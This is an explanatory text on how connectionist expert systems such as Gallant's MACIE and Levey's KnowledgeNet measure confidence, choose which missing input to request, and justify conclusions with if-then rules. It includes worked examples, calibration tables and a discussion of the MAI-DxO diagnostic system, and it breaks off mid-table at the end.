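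Hydrogen faults are ten times as common as fuel cell failures in the test cases, which raises the ratio to 0.59, but the fuel cell is still the better diagnosis. With the other possible faults included, the probabilities are 53% for the fuel cell and 31% for hydrogen. In the factory, where the two faults are equally common, the probabilities are 74% and 4%. The greater importance of hydrogen faults does not justify the network's answer, because the test cases already allow for it. Yet Levey's formula would give the hydrogen diagnosis a Certainty of 100%, because no reading is missing.

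### Several networks side by side

Gallant and Hayashi worked out two ways to measure confidence in MACIE's answers. One is to train several networks for the same task and run them in parallel, each with its own inference engine. If nine of ten networks reach the same conclusion, the user has more reason to trust it than if they are evenly split. Researchers now call such a group an ensemble.

When the networks run together, one may reach a conclusion while another is still undecided, and the two may need different missing inputs. Gallant and Hayashi therefore had to change how MACIE draws conclusions and looks for its next question. They also attached confidence measurements to the if-then rules that it prints as explanations.

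Agreement is most informative when the networks make different mistakes. If two networks were each wrong 20% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 4% of cases. But misleading readings can cause every network to err, and networks trained on the same examples may learn the same errors. Gallant's 5,000 lemonade cases give some idea of how much shared errors matter, although he compared his network with the best possible rule, not a second network.

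| | Cases | Network correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gave the same diagnosis | 4,399 | 3,830 | 87% |
| They gave different diagnoses | 601 | 200 | 33% |

If the errors had been independent, the network and the rule would both have been wrong in about 171 cases. They were both wrong in 681, and in 569 of those they named the same wrong fault. Agreement therefore raised the chance that the network was right only from 81% to 87%. Disagreement was the more useful signal, because the network was usually wrong in the small group of cases where the two disagreed.

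In their second approach, Gallant and Hayashi showed that, under certain standard probability models, MACIE's inferences from partial information deserve as much confidence as its inferences from full information. One such model is Leslie Valiant's model of learning, in which the training examples and later cases come from the same source. The source can follow any pattern, and the learner does not need to know the pattern. With enough examples, a suitable learning method will probably find a network that makes few errors on new cases.

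Stopping early adds no errors, because an early conclusion is wrong exactly when the answer from complete data would have been wrong. This does not apply to tentative decisions. The error rate may also change, even with complete data, if the system moves to a hospital with different patients.

A network's early conclusions can be wrong more often than its conclusions overall. Suppose a network is wrong in 190 of 1,000 cases and can reach an early conclusion in 300 of the 1,000. Stopping early leaves the total at 190 errors, but 100 of them could fall among the 300 early conclusions, in which case a third of those conclusions would be wrong. The builder therefore has to count the errors among early conclusions separately.

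### When an output is a probability

For problems like the lemonade factory, Gallant proved that a network without hidden units can always pick the most probable fault, and he gave the weights for doing so. A gauge with error rate e gets a weight equal to the natural logarithm of (1 - e) ÷ e, with a plus sign if the fault should make the gauge report a problem and a minus sign if it should not. The taste reading, which is wrong 5% of the time, gets a weight of 2.94. The second hydrogen gauge, which is wrong 25% of the time, gets 1.10. A gauge that was wrong half the time would get 0, so it would not affect the result. The bias for each fault is twice the logarithm of its frequency.

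With these weights, the probabilities can also be calculated from the totals, because half the difference between two totals is the logarithm of the odds between the two faults. For the readings discussed above, the fuel cell's total is 1.06 higher than hydrogen's. Half of that is 0.53, which corresponds to odds of 1.7 to 1, the same ratio as their probabilities of 53% and 31%.

The totals in Gallant's trained network have no such meaning, although its answers are almost as good. His learning method, the pocket algorithm, keeps the weights with the best record of correct answers, and only the order of the totals affects that record. Doubling every weight would leave every diagnosis the same but turn odds of 1.7 to 1 into 2.9 to 1.

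Calculated weights also work when some readings are missing. Setting an unknown gauge to 0 removes it from the total, and the network then picks the most probable fault given the remaining gauges. This works if no gauge is completely free of noise, which is the condition Gallant gives, and if each gauge also has the same error rate under every fault, as in the lemonade factory. If a gauge's error rate differs between faults, the bias must also include the logarithm of e(1 - e) for each gauge, and that term stays in the total even when the reading is missing.

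For example, suppose fault A has a probability of 45% and fault B has a probability of 55%. The only gauge is wrong half the time under A and 10% of the time under B. Without a reading, B is the better choice, but the network's totals are -2.98 for A and -3.60 for B, so it chooses A. Gallant's alternative, which avoids this error, is to add an extra input for each gauge that records whether its reading is known.

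Networks with hidden units can learn to output probabilities without anyone calculating the weights. Michael Richard and Richard Lippmann showed in 1991 that this happens when the training target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and training minimizes squared error or a related measure called cross-entropy.

The argument for squared error is short. Take a group of cases with identical inputs, in which a share p belong to the class and the rest do not. If the network outputs y for all of them, the average squared error is

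p(1 - y)² + (1 - p)y² = (y - p)² + p(1 - p).

The second term does not depend on y, so the error is smallest when y equals p. If 70% of the cases belong to the class, an output of 0.7 gives an average error of 0.21, while a confident output of 1 gives 0.30.

Levey's loan network used targets of +1 and -1, which makes the ideal output 2p - 1, where p is the probability that the applicant repays. With a threshold of 0, a Decisiveness of 13.4% would correspond to a 57% chance of repayment. This conversion is valid only if training minimized the squared error and came close to the ideal output, which requires a flexible enough network and enough examples.

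The examples also need the same mix of outcomes as the real applicants. Suppose half of the past borrowers in the training data had defaulted, but only 5% of actual applicants would. A 57% chance of repayment means odds of about 1.3 to 1. Correcting for the different mix multiplies those odds by 19, because repayment is 19 times as common as default among real applicants. This gives odds of about 25 to 1, or a 96% chance of repayment. An output of 57% could describe a very risky applicant or a fairly ordinary one, depending on the mix of outcomes in the training data.

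Filling in averages for missing inputs can also spoil these probabilities, just as it spoiled the decisions of the earlier temperature alarm.

### Checking confidence against results

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. To check it, a builder runs the system on cases not used in training, groups the answers by stated confidence and counts the correct answers in each group. The figures below are invented.

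| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 54 | 54% | 1 point |
| 65% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 5 points |
| 75% | 200 | 138 | 69% | 6 points |
| 85% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 10 points |
| 95% | 300 | 246 | 82% | 13 points |

This system is overconfident, especially when its stated confidence is highest. Its stated confidence averages 81%, but only 72.3% of its answers are correct. Its expected calibration error, a common summary measure, is 8.7 points. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups of answers, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

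Chance can produce small gaps. With 100 answers and 60% of them correct, random variation is typically about 5 points, so the gap in the second row could easily be due to chance. With 300 answers and 82% correct, it is only about 2 points, so the 13-point gap in the last row is almost certainly real. The simplest fix is to report 82% whenever the system would have reported 95%, then repeat the check on new cases.

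The same method can give a practical meaning to scores that are not probabilities. A lender could group past loans by Decisiveness and count how many borrowers in each group repaid. If 93% of borrowers with a Decisiveness between 10% and 20% repaid, the loan officer can use that figure for the next applicant in the group. The lender should count applications with many missing values separately, because a Decisiveness of 10% based on eight inputs may be less reliable than one based on thirteen. Lenders learn only whether the loans they made were repaid, so the counts provide little information about the people they turned down.

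Good calibration alone does not make confidence figures useful. A system that reported 81% confidence in every lemonade diagnosis would be almost perfectly calibrated on Gallant's test cases, but the operator could not use its figures to tell the 601 cases in which the network and the best rule disagreed from the 4,399 in which they agreed.

Builders can also train a second network to estimate how wrong the first one is likely to be in each case. *Error Estimation by Series Association for Neural Network Systems* gives the second network the original inputs together with the first network's output. The paper tests the method on a simple mathematical function and on fault diagnosis in nuclear power plants. The estimated error addresses the doctor's question more directly than Certainty or Decisiveness does. But the second network also learns from examples, so its estimates need checking on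 new cases too.

Some systems express confidence in words. Hayashi's system uses phrases such as "possibly true", and a language model can add "I'm 90% sure" or "probably" to its answer. A language model produces these words in the same way as the rest of its text, so they don't necessarily measure anything. They can still be well calibrated, and a tester can check this with the same kind of table by collecting all the answers marked "90% sure", or all those marked "probably", and counting how many are correct.

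The result applies only to questions like the ones in the test. A model that reports 90% confidence every time and gets 90% of easy questions right is well calibrated on those questions. If it then gets half of a harder set right with the same reported confidence, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. Running the same question through the model several times is another check, much like running several networks in parallel. It has a similar weakness, since a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time.

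## Choosing which missing input to ask for

When the K and U test does not settle a decision, the system has to ask for more information. The choice of question matters because one good question can make several others unnecessary, and in medicine, answering a question may require a blood test or a biopsy. MACIE chooses by the size of the weights. Levey's KnowledgeNet tests how much each possible answer would change the output, and later systems learn from past cases which questions are worth asking.

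### How MACIE finds its next question

MACIE starts from its goals, the variables it exists to decide, such as whether to give a particular drug. Gallant describes the search in his patent:

1. Take the undecided goal whose likelihood has the largest absolute value.
2. Among the unknown variables that feed into it, find the one with the largest absolute weight.
3. If that variable is an input, ask the user for it.
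4. If it is something the system works out for itself, such as a disease, repeat step 2 for that variable.

If one branch contains nothing to ask about, MACIE tries the variable with the next-largest weight, and eventually the next goal. After each answer it runs the K and U test again and starts a new search. If it finds no useful input under any goal, it prints "No more useful information remains to be determined".

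The search works well for the earlier unit with inputs for fever, a rash and a high white cell count. Suppose the patient has a fever and the other two inputs are unknown. MACIE asks for the count, which has the largest weight. A high count gives K = 6 and a normal one gives K = -4, and the rash can only change the total by 2, so either result determines the unit's output. Asking about the rash first would have wasted a question, because the count could still have reversed the output whether or not the patient had a rash.

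Gallant starts with the goal whose likelihood is largest in absolute value because he expects it to be closest to a conclusion. This goal may be one that the system has nearly ruled out. If one disease has a likelihood of -0.45 and another has 0.05, MACIE pursues the first, even if the second is far more dangerous and its outcome is still very uncertain.

The weights of a single output can also be a poor guide when several outputs compete. In the earlier example with outputs G1, G2 and G3, MACIE asks for V3, the only input that could still affect the result. If V1 had a weight of 10 for every output, it would have the largest weight in each row but still make no difference, because it would raise or lower all three totals equally.

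The patent also allows for the cost of obtaining an input, in money or effort. In one version, MACIE asks for the cheapest unknown input. In another, it divides each goal's likelihood by the cost of settling that goal, which Gallant defines as the total cost of the smallest set of inputs that would settle it. MACIE then pursues the goal with the highest ratio and asks for either its cheapest input or the one with the largest weight. The second version is more sensible because a cheap question may be useless, but the smallest set is hard to find before the answers are known.

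Gallant also mentions the option of multiplying each variable's weight by its likelihood in step 2. This favours diseases that are already close to a conclusion. But it cannot rank ordinary inputs, because an unknown input normally has a likelihood of 0, which makes the product 0 whatever the weight.

### A consultation that ends after three questions

The six-rule medical example shows how much the order of questions depends on the method. Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas trace a consultation with their hybrid engine, which starts from the rules instead of the goals. For each undecided rule, it divides the absolute value of K by U. A ratio above 1 means the rule is decided, so the engine works on the rule with the highest ratio below 1 and asks about its most heavily weighted unknown condition. It gives priority to rules that the latest answer affected.

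For the earlier patient with hair loss, the engine chooses its three questions like this:

| Rule the engine works on | Ratio | Question | Answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercilliosis | 0.73 | Swollen feet? | No | Still undecided |
| Supercilliosis | 0.50 | Red ears? | No | The patient has the disease |
| Placibin | 0.33 | Placibin allergy? | No | Placibin recommended, then Posiboost |

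Before the third question, Namastosis had a ratio of 0.50, higher than Placibin's 0.33. The engine passed over Namastosis because the diagnosis of Supercilliosis had just changed the total for Placibin and had no effect on Namastosis. Without that priority, the engine would have asked about dizziness, which turned out to be unnecessary.

The engine's output does not mention that Namastosis is still undecided. This omission does not affect the choice between these drugs, but a doctor might reasonably assume that a system that diagnosed one disease had ruled out the other. The patient has Namastosis under three of the four possible combinations of answers about dizziness and sensitive aretha. A builder could prevent this misunderstanding by listing undecided diseases with the result, or by making the diseases goals and accepting a longer consultation. Gallant's patent similarly lets the builder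 choose whether MACIE stops after deciding one goal or continues until no further input could affect any goal.

On the same six units, MACIE would have asked this patient the same three questions in a different order. With only hair loss known, the first Posiboost rule has a likelihood of 0.06 and Placibin has 0.01, so the search starts at Posiboost. That rule's only unknown input is Placibin, whose largest weight, 5.4, is on the allergy input. MACIE would therefore ask about the allergy first. Since this patient doesn't have it, MACIE would then ask about swollen feet and red ears.

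If an otherwise identical patient were allergic, MACIE would finish after one question, while the hybrid engine would ask all three because it asks about the allergy last. The allergy gives Placibin K = -7.6 and U = 6.4, which rules it out, and Posiboost is then ruled out too.

### The 2001 comparison

One patient cannot show which method asks fewer questions overall. Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas compared their engine with MACIE and with a "recency inference engine" that Ghalwash published in 1998. Ghalwash's engine and theirs measure how close a unit is to a conclusion in much the same way. They started every consultation with no inputs known, and counted the questions each system asked and the conditions it examined while calculating.

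| | Hybrid engine | MACIE | Ghalwash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented diseases, 56 cases: questions | 202 | 231 | 207 |
| Invented diseases: conditions examined | 586 | 986 | 882 |
| Contact lenses, 24 cases: questions | 79 | 101 | 80 |
| Contact lenses: conditions examined | 602 | 443 | 886 |

On the invented diseases, the hybrid engine asked an average of 3.6 out of six possible questions per patient, while MACIE asked 4.1. On the contact-lens fitting problem, the hybrid engine asked 22% fewer questions than MACIE. It asked only five fewer questions in total than Ghalwash's engine on the first problem and one fewer on the second. The hybrid engine needed the least calculation on the invented diseases, but MACIE needed less than it did on the contact lenses.

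These figures are weak evidence about how to choose questions. The hybrid engine worked on neurules, while the other two worked on networks built with Gallant's technique, so both the search and the stored knowledge differed. A fair test of the search would run all three engines on the same units.

The cases are also artificial. The 56 patients are the combinations of six symptoms left over after the eight training examples, and each counts once. Some combinations are more common than others in real patients, so a method that does well on the common ones could be much better in practice than its total suggests. The right treatment for the 56 is also unknown, because the diseases exist only in the eight examples. The comparison would therefore have favoured the system that asked fewer questions even if the two systems recommended different drugs for the same patient.

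Prentzas and Hatzilygeroudis (2021) returned to the subject twenty years later, testing several variations of the reasoning in connectionist expert systems. They found that one generally did better than the others. They also made their own engine more efficient by changing the order in which it considers rules.

### Trying out the answers

Levey objected that MACIE names a single input and doesn't show the user how the others compare. A user who can't supply that input, such as an operator whose hydrogen gauge is broken or a doctor whose laboratory is closed, needs to know what to try next. KnowledgeNet therefore ranks all the missing inputs.

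To do this, it takes one unknown input at a time and gives it a few test values. A yes/no input gets both of its values, and an input such as region gets each of its possible values. For a number, Levey uses a low and a high value, for example the points one quarter and three quarters of the way between the variable's minimum and maximum. For each test value, the program measures how far the output moves from its present level, at which the input is still unknown. The input's influence is the average size of these changes:

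influence = (sum of |output with test value - present output|) ÷ (number of test values)

The program then rescales the results so that the largest is 100. If several outputs compete, it uses changes in the winner's lead instead of changes in a single output.

When only the loan applicant's credit-report values were known, the most valuable missing inputs were the number of bankcard accounts and the time in the applicant's job, and the least valuable was the time at the current address. The calculation is quick because changing one input affects only some of the sums in the network, so each test uses 6 of the 42 weights.

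For a single unit with an S-shaped transfer function and yes/no inputs, Levey's method puts the inputs in the same order as ranking them by weight. The method becomes more useful with hidden units, where the effect of one input depends on the others. Suppose savings (s) and other debts (d) are each +1 if the applicant has them and -1 if not, and savings affect a loan decision only through one hidden unit, which applies tanh to 3d + s - 3. For an applicant with debts, the hidden unit's output is 0.76 with savings and -0.76 without. For an applicant without debts, it is almost exactly -1 either way. The weight on savings is 1 for both applicants, but asking about savings is worthwhile only for the one with debts.

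Using absolute values also solves the problem, described earlier, that filling in the average temperature hides the danger from the temperature alarm. A low and a high test value would both set off the alarm, so the missing temperature would have a large influence.

Levey's measure still gives every test value equal weight, so an answer that occurs in one case in a thousand affects the ranking as much as one that occurs in half of them. The measure also tracks changes in the output, which may not change the decision. If the output is 0.8 and the threshold is 0, an input that can change the output by 0.3 cannot reverse the decision on its own, but a smaller change could reverse it if the output were close to 0.

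### What an answer is worth

An answer is valuable if it is likely to change what the user does, and if the benefit of that change outweighs the loss from asking, such as time or money. Decision theorists call this net benefit the value of information. It equals the expected loss from deciding now, minus the expected loss from deciding after the answer, minus the loss from asking.

Take the patient with a fever and a rash, for whom a normal white cell count would reverse the present answer, "true". Suppose a wrong treatment decision does the equivalent of $1,000 of harm and the test costs $50. If 60% of such patients have a high count, deciding now is wrong for the other 40%:

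0.40 × $1,000 - $50 = $350

The test is well worth ordering. But if 98% of such patients have a high count, the value is

0.02 × $1,000 - $50 = -$30

and the doctor should treat without it. The weight of the count is 5 in both cases, so MACIE would ask for it in both. Levey's influence would not change either. The calculation assumes that the network is right once it has the count. If it often isn't, the test is worth less than $350 even in the first case.

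An input can also have a large weight but add little because another input already provides most of the same information. Gallant's lemonade factory illustrates this well because its fault frequencies and gauge errors are known. The lemon juice and temperature readings are each wrong 10% of the time, so their best possible weights, calculated from the error rates, both have size 2.20. Either reading alone raises the chance of naming the right fault on Gallant's test cases from 51% to 69%.

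Now suppose the operator has tasted the lemonade and it is bad. The most likely diagnosis is a hydrogen fault, at 58%. The juice reading would add little, because most faults that spoil the taste also spoil that reading. A bad reading would raise the probability of a hydrogen fault to 66% and a normal one would lower it to 29%, but hydrogen would remain the best diagnosis either way. The temperature is the better gauge to read next, even though the two gauges have equal weights. A normal temperature would make a lemon squeezer fault the most likely diagnosis, so checking it raises the operator's chance of being right from 58% to 63%.

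These calculations need probabilities, which MACIE's network does not contain. Gallant could have estimated them from the lemonade examples, but a network trained on eight invented patients has no data from which to estimate them. His rule needs only the weights, which the system already has.

### Learning which questions to ask

Researchers now call this problem active feature acquisition, a "feature" being an input. Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, define it as obtaining inputs one after another for each case so as to balance the quality of the prediction against the cost. A typical method tries to minimize

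expected loss from wrong answers + α × total cost of the inputs

where a larger α makes the system stop sooner. Unlike MACIE, these methods aim to predict the true answer, not just to find out what the network would say with complete data.

A common rule is to ask for the input with the highest expected information gain per unit of cost. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. For the patient with a missing white cell count, the count removes all uncertainty about the network's answer, so the gain is 0.97 bits if 60% of such patients have a high count and 0.14 bits if 98% do. If the test's price is the same, its gain per unit of cost is about seven times as high in the first case. The lemon juice reading also has some information gain, because it reduces the operator's uncertainty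 even though it leaves the best diagnosis unchanged.

The weakness of this rule is that it looks only one question ahead. In the earlier alarm example, the alarm should sound when exactly one of two gauges reports a fault. Suppose each gauge reports a fault half the time, independently of the other. After one reading, the chance that the alarm should sound is still 50%, so each gauge has an information gain of zero, even though the two readings together determine the answer. A system using this rule would therefore choose almost any other input before either gauge.

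*AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests learned methods on an artificial dataset that is a larger version of this trap. The useful inputs are in one of several blocks of ten, and a separate input shows which block to use but gives no information about the answer by itself. With three blocks and no noise, a method that maximizes information gain needs 5.69 inputs on average to be certain of the answer, while the best strategy needs 3.25. With five blocks, the first figure rises to 8.94 but the second stays at 3.25, because the best strategy always begins by asking for the input that shows which block to use.

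Planning several questions ahead should solve this, but reinforcement learning, one way to do it, was unreliable in practice. In this approach, a program goes through many simulated consultations and learns from their final results. As *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) explains, the trained program scores each missing input by how well the whole consultation should go if it asks for that input next. On the five-block problem, only one of the reinforcement-learning methods that Schütz and colleagues examined learned to ask for the crucial input consistently, and even that one did not always ask for it first. Another never asked for it.

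One benchmark compares ten methods on artificial and real data, including medical records, bank marketing and images. The methods that look only one question ahead were often among the best and trained much faster. Planning further ahead clearly helped on some datasets, including one from a clinical trial. AACO, the most successful planning method, doesn't use reinforcement learning.

A fixed list of questions, the same for everybody, was among the best choices for diagnosing diabetes, predicting deaths in intensive care and predicting the results of bank marketing. These tests fixed the number of questions per case, so the adaptive methods could not ask fewer questions in easy cases and more in hard ones. Still, a builder should try a fixed list before adding anything as elaborate as MACIE's search. The list is easier to explain to users and needs no calculation during the consultation,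 so it is the better choice if it does as well.

These methods usually learn from records in which every input is known for every past case. Hospitals rarely have such records, since doctors order a test mainly for patients who seem to need it. A program that learns only from those patients may badly misjudge what the test would show in others. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) is part of a recent effort to deal with missing data of this kind.

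### Language models that question and order tests

All these systems choose from a fixed list of inputs. A language model can generate questions about anything it can put into words, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts might matter.

MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is a prominent example. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced it with SDBench, a test made from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system begins with very little information. At each turn it can ask a question, order a test or give its final diagnosis. A program called the Gatekeeper has the case record and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. Every test adds its estimated price to the bill.

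MAI-DxO makes a language model play a panel of doctors who discuss what to do next. In the version that Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes, the panel also checks the cost of a proposed test and reviews its own reasoning before going ahead. This resembles a value-of-information calculation, but the language model itself estimates what a test is worth. MAI-DxO has no equivalent of the K and U test, so it cannot guarantee that the findings it didn't ask for would leave the diagnosis unchanged.

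The best evidence that the procedure improves the choice of questions comes from comparing the same language models with and without it. In 2025, MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of every model Microsoft tried, to 85.5% with OpenAI's o3, and lowered the cost of tests compared with using strong models directly. The models' medical knowledge stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from how they gathered and weighed the evidence. The comparison does not separate these two effects, because the panel also reviews the diagnosis.

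Microsoft published a study in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult journal cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. These gaps are weaker evidence about how well each chose what to ask than the 2025 comparison is, because the system and the doctors also differed in what they knew, and a doctor who has never heard of a rare disease will miss it even with all the right test results.

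The choice of doctors probably widened the gap on the hardest cases. TechCrunch objected that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams, as 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The same article includes Microsoft's estimate that MAI-DxO cut the cost of diagnosis to between a third and a half of the cost with existing systems.

That saving depends on the simulation. If MAI-DxO orders a test that the original doctors never did, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. This is a reasonable way to avoid giving away which tests mattered, but it means the study cannot show what the extra test would really have revealed. The prices are estimates too, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Simulated patients also never refuse a biopsy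 or get worse while waiting for a result, and both can change which test a doctor should order first. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of the system with real patients.

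## Justifying one conclusion with an if-then rule

MACIE explains a conclusion by printing an if-then rule, such as "if the patient has hair loss and no red ears, then the disease is Supercilliosis". The network contains no rules, so MACIE builds this one from the weights of one unit and the facts of the current case. It picks a few known facts that would have been enough by themselves to reach the conclusion.

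### How MACIE composes a rule

Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, summarizes the procedure from Gallant's 1988 article on connectionist expert systems. For a unit whose output is true, it has three steps:

1. List the known inputs that pushed the total upwards.
2. Sort them by absolute weight, with the largest first.
3. Add them to the rule one at a time until the weights in the rule add up to more than the weights left out, ignoring signs.

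An input raises the total if it is true and has a positive weight, or if it is false and has a negative weight. For a unit whose output is false, the same steps apply to the inputs that lowered the total.

The third step is another form of the K and U test. If the inputs in the rule were the only ones known, they would add their full weights to K, because they all push in the same direction, and all the other weights would go into U. If the weights in K outweigh those in U, the unknown inputs cannot reverse the answer.

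K also includes the bias, which Baron's summary omits. Take the unit with a bias of -1 and weights of 2 for fever, 2 for a rash and 5 for a high white cell count, and a patient who has all three. The count's weight of 5 is more than the other two combined, so the steps as listed would produce the rule "if the count is high, the patient has the disease". But a patient with a high count and neither of the other signs scores -1 + 5 - 2 - 2 = 0, which is not above the threshold. With the bias included, the count alone gives K = 4 and U = 4, so the rule needs a second condition, either the fever or the rash.

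In other cases a rule is possible only because of the bias. In the six-unit medical example, Biramibio has a bias of -4.0, and hair loss alone rules the drug out. The weight on hair loss is 3.6 in absolute terms and the other two weights add up to 6.4, so without the bias MACIE would have a firm conclusion and no rule to justify it. The full condition for a true output is

weights in the rule + bias > weights left out

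and for a false output the bias is subtracted instead of added. Gallant's patent treats the bias as the weight of an extra input that is always known, so his program may well have counted it in this step too.

The same calculation works for competing outputs if each weight is replaced by the difference between two outputs' weights. In Gallant's example with outputs G1, G2 and G3, G1 wins once the user reports that V3 is true. Against G3, the difference in bias is -2 and V3 contributes 9, which gives G1 a lead of 7. V1 and V2 cannot reverse this because they contribute at most 1 each. Against G2, V3 and the bias together contribute 11, and the other inputs at most 3. So "if V3 is true, choose G1" is a complete justification, and it leaves out V2 even though the system knew its value.

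### Why opposing evidence drops out

Suppose a unit's output is true, so that the margin is K - U, and the program pretends not to know one of its inputs, which has the weight w. What happens to the margin depends on which side the input was on:

- A supporting input had added |w| to K. Without it, K falls by |w| and U rises by |w|, so the margin shrinks by 2|w|.
- An opposing input had taken |w| away from K. Without it, K rises by |w| and U also rises by |w|, so the margin stays the same.

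The same result holds for a false output, with the signs reversed. The test assumes the worst possible value for every unknown input, and a known input that opposes the conclusion already has its worst value. Treating that input as unknown therefore cannot make the worst case any worse.

Opposing facts are never needed to guarantee a unit's output, so MACIE can discard them all in its first step. Any other method that looked for the smallest set of facts that guarantees a single unit's output would also discard them.

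Taking the largest weights first also gives the shortest possible rule. A set of supporting inputs is sufficient for a true output if its weights add up to more than

(sum of all the absolute weights - bias) ÷ 2

For the unit with fever, rash and white cell count, this is (9 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5, which the count's weight equals but does not exceed. If the three heaviest supporting inputs fall short of the required amount, every other group of three does too. No condition in the finished rule is superfluous. The rule was insufficient before MACIE added the last and lightest condition, so removing any one of the heavier conditions would also make it insufficient. These guarantees apply to one unit at a time and are much harder to get for a whole network.

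### A correct rule that leaves out the main objection

Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas print the rules that their program produced for the patient with hair loss. Their procedure closely resembles MACIE's: it keeps the conditions that helped the conclusion and drops the lightest ones if they are not necessary. The rule for Supercilliosis has two conditions, hair loss and no red ears. The unit's calculation has four parts:

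| Part of the total | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Bias | -0.4 |
| Hair loss | +3.6 |
| No swollen feet | -3.6 |
| No red ears | +0.8 |
| Total | 0.4 |

The rule is correct. Both printed conditions are necessary, and the third fact, about the feet, is not. If the feet are unknown, K rises to 4.0 and U to 3.6, so the margin is still 0.4. If the ears are also unknown, the margin falls by twice 0.8, to -1.2, and the program can no longer draw the conclusion.

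A doctor would still want to know that the feet are not swollen, because this counts against the disease exactly as much as the hair loss counts for it. The ears, a minor sign, therefore decide the diagnosis. The total is 0.4, whereas a patient with all the supporting signs would score 7.6. If training had given swollen feet a weight of 4.1 instead of 3.6, the diagnosis would have been reversed. The rule shows none of this. The doctor cannot even tell from it whether anybody examined the feet, because the rule would be the same if nobody had.

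The omission could be more serious when Gallant's lemonade network diagnoses a hydrogen fault despite two normal hydrogen gauges. If a normal hydrogen gauge counts against a hydrogen fault, MACIE's procedure will leave both gauges out of the rule. The operator would see only symptoms consistent with a hydrogen fault, without the two readings that make a broken fuel cell the more probable cause.

Baron reports that doctors judged the rules from Gallant's medical network "reasonable". That is mildly encouraging, but a reviewer who sees only a rule's conditions cannot object to the ones left out. For a single unit, the program can solve this simply by printing the whole table of contributions. With dozens of inputs, it could instead print the rule, then the strongest facts against it, then the total.

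### A printed rule that contradicts its network

Another rule that Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas print recommends the drug Placibin if the patient has Supercilliosis and is allergic to Placibin. The patient in their example had said he was not allergic.

The rule is wrong, because the network never recommends the drug to a patient who has both the disease and an allergy. The bias is -2.2, the allergy contributes -5.4 and the disease +4.6, so K = -3.0. The only other input, Namastosis, has a weight of 1.8, which is too small to bring the total above zero. The correct condition is the absence of an allergy, which, together with the disease, made Placibin a firm conclusion in the earlier consultation.

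This is probably an error in the printed table, not in the method. According to the paper, a false condition should appear negated in the rule, and the program did this correctly for the red ears. A doctor would surely notice that an allergy is a strange reason to prescribe a drug, but might miss the same mistake in a rule about an enzyme level.

A program can catch such errors before anyone reads the rule. It treats the printed conditions as the only known inputs, runs the K and U test on the unit and compares the result with the rule's conclusion. This takes one addition per input. A rule that passes describes the unit correctly, but the unit's conclusions about patients may still be wrong.

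Gallant's patent uses nearly the same test in reverse during training, starting from a rule that an expert can supply, such as "if the patient is allergic to cacamycin, do not administer cacamycin" (cacamycin is an invented drug). The learning program checks whether the weights of the rule's inputs outweigh those of all the irrelevant inputs. If they do not, it shrinks the irrelevant weights and adjusts the others in the rule's favour. Building the rule into training is safer than relying on somebody to spot a violation in an explanation later.

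### Chains of rules

The Placibin rule includes Supercilliosis, which the patient never reported. The program inferred it, so it has to print a second rule to justify that inference. The patient in Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas's example gets four rules in all. Tracing these rules back to the symptoms, with the allergy corrected, shows that hair loss, no red ears and no Placibin allergy are enough to guarantee that the program recommends both drugs.

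A chain of rules can mislead even if every rule in it is correct and as short as possible. For the patient discussed earlier, who has no hair loss, no swollen feet and no Placibin allergy, Posiboost is already ruled out, although the K and U test cannot detect this. If he then reports dizziness, the program concludes that he has Namastosis and should get both Placibin and Biramibio, and that he should therefore not get Posiboost.

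MACIE's procedure would justify withholding Posiboost by citing the other two drugs. It would justify its conclusion about each of those drugs partly by citing Namastosis, and Namastosis by citing the dizziness. A doctor who followed this chain to its end would find dizziness among the reasons for withholding Posiboost. Without the dizziness, the patient would not have Namastosis and the program would recommend neither of the other drugs, but it would still withhold Posiboost.

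The rules give conditions that are enough to guarantee an answer. People often read an explanation as showing what would have changed the answer, which can be different when there is more than one way to reach the same answer.

Baron notes that Gallant added extra cells, which have no medical meaning, to help a network distinguish cases. When a chain in MACIE includes a condition like "cell 12 is true", the doctor learns nothing from it, and the rule that explains cell 12 may not help much either. Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas avoid these cells by giving one conclusion several units when a single unit cannot fit the examples, as they did for Posiboost. They state that their program therefore prints fewer rules than MACIE for the same conclusions, but they do not report how many fewer.

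### Levey's two explanations

*A neural network with expert system functionality*, the European filing for KnowledgeNet's method, makes two criticisms of MACIE's rules. The rules are available only for conclusions, so a user cannot find out why the system favours an answer before that answer is certain. They also don't show how much each condition contributed, whether or not the condition appears in the rule.

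KnowledgeNet deals with both by temporarily treating one known input at a time as unknown. The method Levey calls Decision Explanation works for any decision. The program replaces the input with the value it normally uses for an unknown, such as the mean, and recalculates the output. If the decision is "true", the input's contribution is the amount by which the output falls, so an input that was lowering the output gets a negative contribution. The program rescales the contributions so that the largest has an absolute value of 100. It then sorts the inputs into those that support the decision, those that weaken it and those whose contribution is below a limit the user sets.

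Conclusion Explanation follows the same steps, but instead of the output it measures the low bound for "true" and the high bound for "false".

On the loan application with eleven known values, the two explanations gave different accounts of the same approval:

| | Decision Explanation | Conclusion Explanation |
|---|---|---|
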